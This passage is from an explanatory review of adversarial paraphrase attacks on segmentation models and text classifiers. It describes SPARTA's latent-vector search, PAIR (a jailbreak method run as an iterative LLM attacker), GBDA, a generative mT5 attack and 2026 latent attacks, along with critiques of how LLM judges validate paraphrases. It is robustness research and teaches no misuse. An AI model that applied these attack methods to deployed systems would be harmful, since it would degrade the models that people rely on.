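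Zinkovich and colleagues tested SONAR on 790 segmentation queries without training it on any such queries. Its reconstructions had a BLEU score of 0.72 on a scale of 0 to 1. ARAE reached a similar score after Cífka and colleagues retuned it, but on the kind of news summary it had been trained on. SONAR also grouped paraphrases about as well as CLIP, a well-known encoder that can't turn its vectors back into text. The grouping got worse for longer sentences, and one of the 768 numbers in each vector had a correlation of −0.96 with length, so distance between vectors still depends partly on things other than meaning.

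The search draws its samples from a normal distribution,

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu, \operatorname{diag}(\sigma^2)\right)$$

whose centre $\mu$ starts at the vector $z_0$ of the original query. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw 32 vectors and decode them into queries.
2. Give each query to the segmentation model with the image, and compute the reward, which is minus the IoU.
3. Shift $\mu$ and adjust the spread $\sigma$ so that vectors with above-average rewards become more likely.
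4. Decode the new $\mu$ and save the sentence as a candidate.

Step 3 uses proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much one update can change the distribution. A penalty proportional to $\|\mu - z_0\|^2$ keeps the distribution's centre, $\mu$, near the original, $z_0$.

Unlike the 2017 search, SPARTA uses every sample to choose where to look next, which is possible because the IoU changes gradually. With a hard-label classifier, all the rewards would be equal until a sample succeeded, so they would give no direction for updating $\mu$. SPARTA also needs the correct region for each image to compute the reward.

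### Against a language model that simply rewrites

An alternative approach is to prompt a language model for a paraphrase, without modifying a vector. Zinkovich and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B in two ways. In the simpler one, they requested a single paraphrase. The other used PAIR, a method from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. In PAIR, the language model receives its previous attempt and the resulting IoU, along with a request for a better paraphrase, and this is repeated ten times. They also tested GBDA, a white-box attack that replaces words.

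An attack succeeded if its paraphrase passed an automatic check for validity and cut the IoU by at least 10% of its original value, for example from 0.80 to 0.72. These are average success rates over six versions of the target models, with 300 queries from each dataset:

| Attack | LLMSeg-40k | ReasonSeg |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 5% | 8% |
| Qwen3, one paraphrase | 21% | 21% |
| Qwen3 with PAIR | 22% | 25% |
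| SPARTA | 39% | 32% |

SPARTA had the highest success rate for every model on LLMSeg-40k and for five of the six on ReasonSeg. The exception was LISA++, where PAIR succeeded on 31.8% of queries and SPARTA on 23.1%. Taking the best paraphrase from any attack raised the success rate to as much as 68.7%, so the attacks often found different failures.

The comparison is uneven, however, because SPARTA's settings allow it 3,200 queries to the segmentation model for each sentence (100 rounds of 32 samples), while PAIR gets ten attempts and the simple version gets one. Even that single attempt, made without feedback, succeeded about a fifth of the time. A fairer test would let the language model write a few thousand paraphrases and keep the most damaging. Zinkovich and colleagues also didn't try plain random sampling around SONAR's vectors, which would have separated the benefit of the autoencoder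 from that of the learning.

Even so, the result is encouraging for latent search. Vectors near a SONAR code decode to acceptable paraphrases often enough to compete with a strong language model, and the attacker doesn't need to train a generative model. Some of the sentences still sound unnatural, which Zinkovich and colleagues attribute to the autoencoder.

A language model can also be trained to generate attacks. In *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) started with mT5, a model pretrained on over a hundred languages, and trained it to paraphrase. They then trained it further to lower a classifier's confidence in the correct label. Other loss terms preserve the meaning and language of the text and keep the model close to the original paraphraser. Training needs the classifier's gradient, but each attack afterwards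 takes a single pass.

On reviews and tweets of up to 32 tokens in five languages, Roth and colleagues' attack matched word-replacement attacks that ran for much longer. More training made the attack stronger but the text worse, so they stopped training when a combined score for the two no longer improved. Latent search has a similar trade-off, but it depends on the distance from the original vector instead of training time.

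### Can a program judge a paraphrase?

SPARTA's success rates depend on the automatic check. A language model scores each paraphrase from 1 to 5, and only a 5 passes. A text filter then rejects changes to capitalisation or final punctuation, and a sentence encoder rejects any paraphrase whose similarity to the original is below 0.825.

To test this check, Zinkovich and colleagues labelled 310 pairs of original and altered queries themselves. The pairs came from SPARTA and the other attacks, and 210 of them had a score of 5 from the language model. These are the results for Qwen3-32B as the judge:

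| Check | Share of accepted pairs that were valid | Share of valid pairs accepted | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 48.0% | 96.4% | 0.641 |
| Detailed instruction with examples | 53.0% | 94.6% | 0.680 |
| The same, with both filters | 67.1% | 84.7% | 0.749 |

With a short instruction, the judge was wrong about more than half of the paraphrases it accepted. Its worst errors were accepting long-winded rewrites, such as when PAIR turned "the sauce" into a riddle about "the component that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish". The filters helped, but about a third of the accepted pairs were still invalid. Even the final figures may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers chose the 0.825 threshold on the same 310 pairs.

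If a third of SPARTA's successes were invalid, its average on LLMSeg-40k would fall from 39% to about 26%. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the sample deliberately included many long paraphrases and the researchers don't give the judge's accuracy for each attack. The judge's errors may affect SPARTA more than its rivals. SPARTA submits up to 100 candidates per query, and the evaluation keeps the most damaging one that passes, so one wrongly accepted sentence is enough to count as a success. An invalid paraphrase that refers to a different object also tends to do the most damage.

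People could settle this by checking the final examples each attack selects, without knowing which attack produced them. The 2017 experiments lacked such a check, and later work that replaced the text model still needs one.

### Latent attacks in 2026

For images, researchers now use pretrained autoencoders in much the same way. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) presents an attack that uses the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The attack encodes a picture, changes the code by following the gradient of a classifier that the attacker controls, and decodes the result to fool other classifiers. The gradient passes through the decoder without the approximations that text requires.

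Attacks of this kind on text classifiers are harder to find. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) surveys attacks that use diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in many small steps. It describes an attack by Qiu and colleagues that changes a text's vectors to fool a substitute classifier and relies on the result also fooling the real classifier. The survey calls this line of work "essentially uncultivated", unlike the use of diffusion models to jailbreak chatbots. It lists an attack with a modern text diffusion model as one of the more tractable opportunities.

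GAversary, which Singh and colleagues published in the same month, still works word by word. In a news story about space tourism, it changed "Congress" to "Senate" in the headline and "final frontier" to "ultimate frontier" in the text. The edits are small and easy to check, and the attacker doesn't need an autoencoder to make them.
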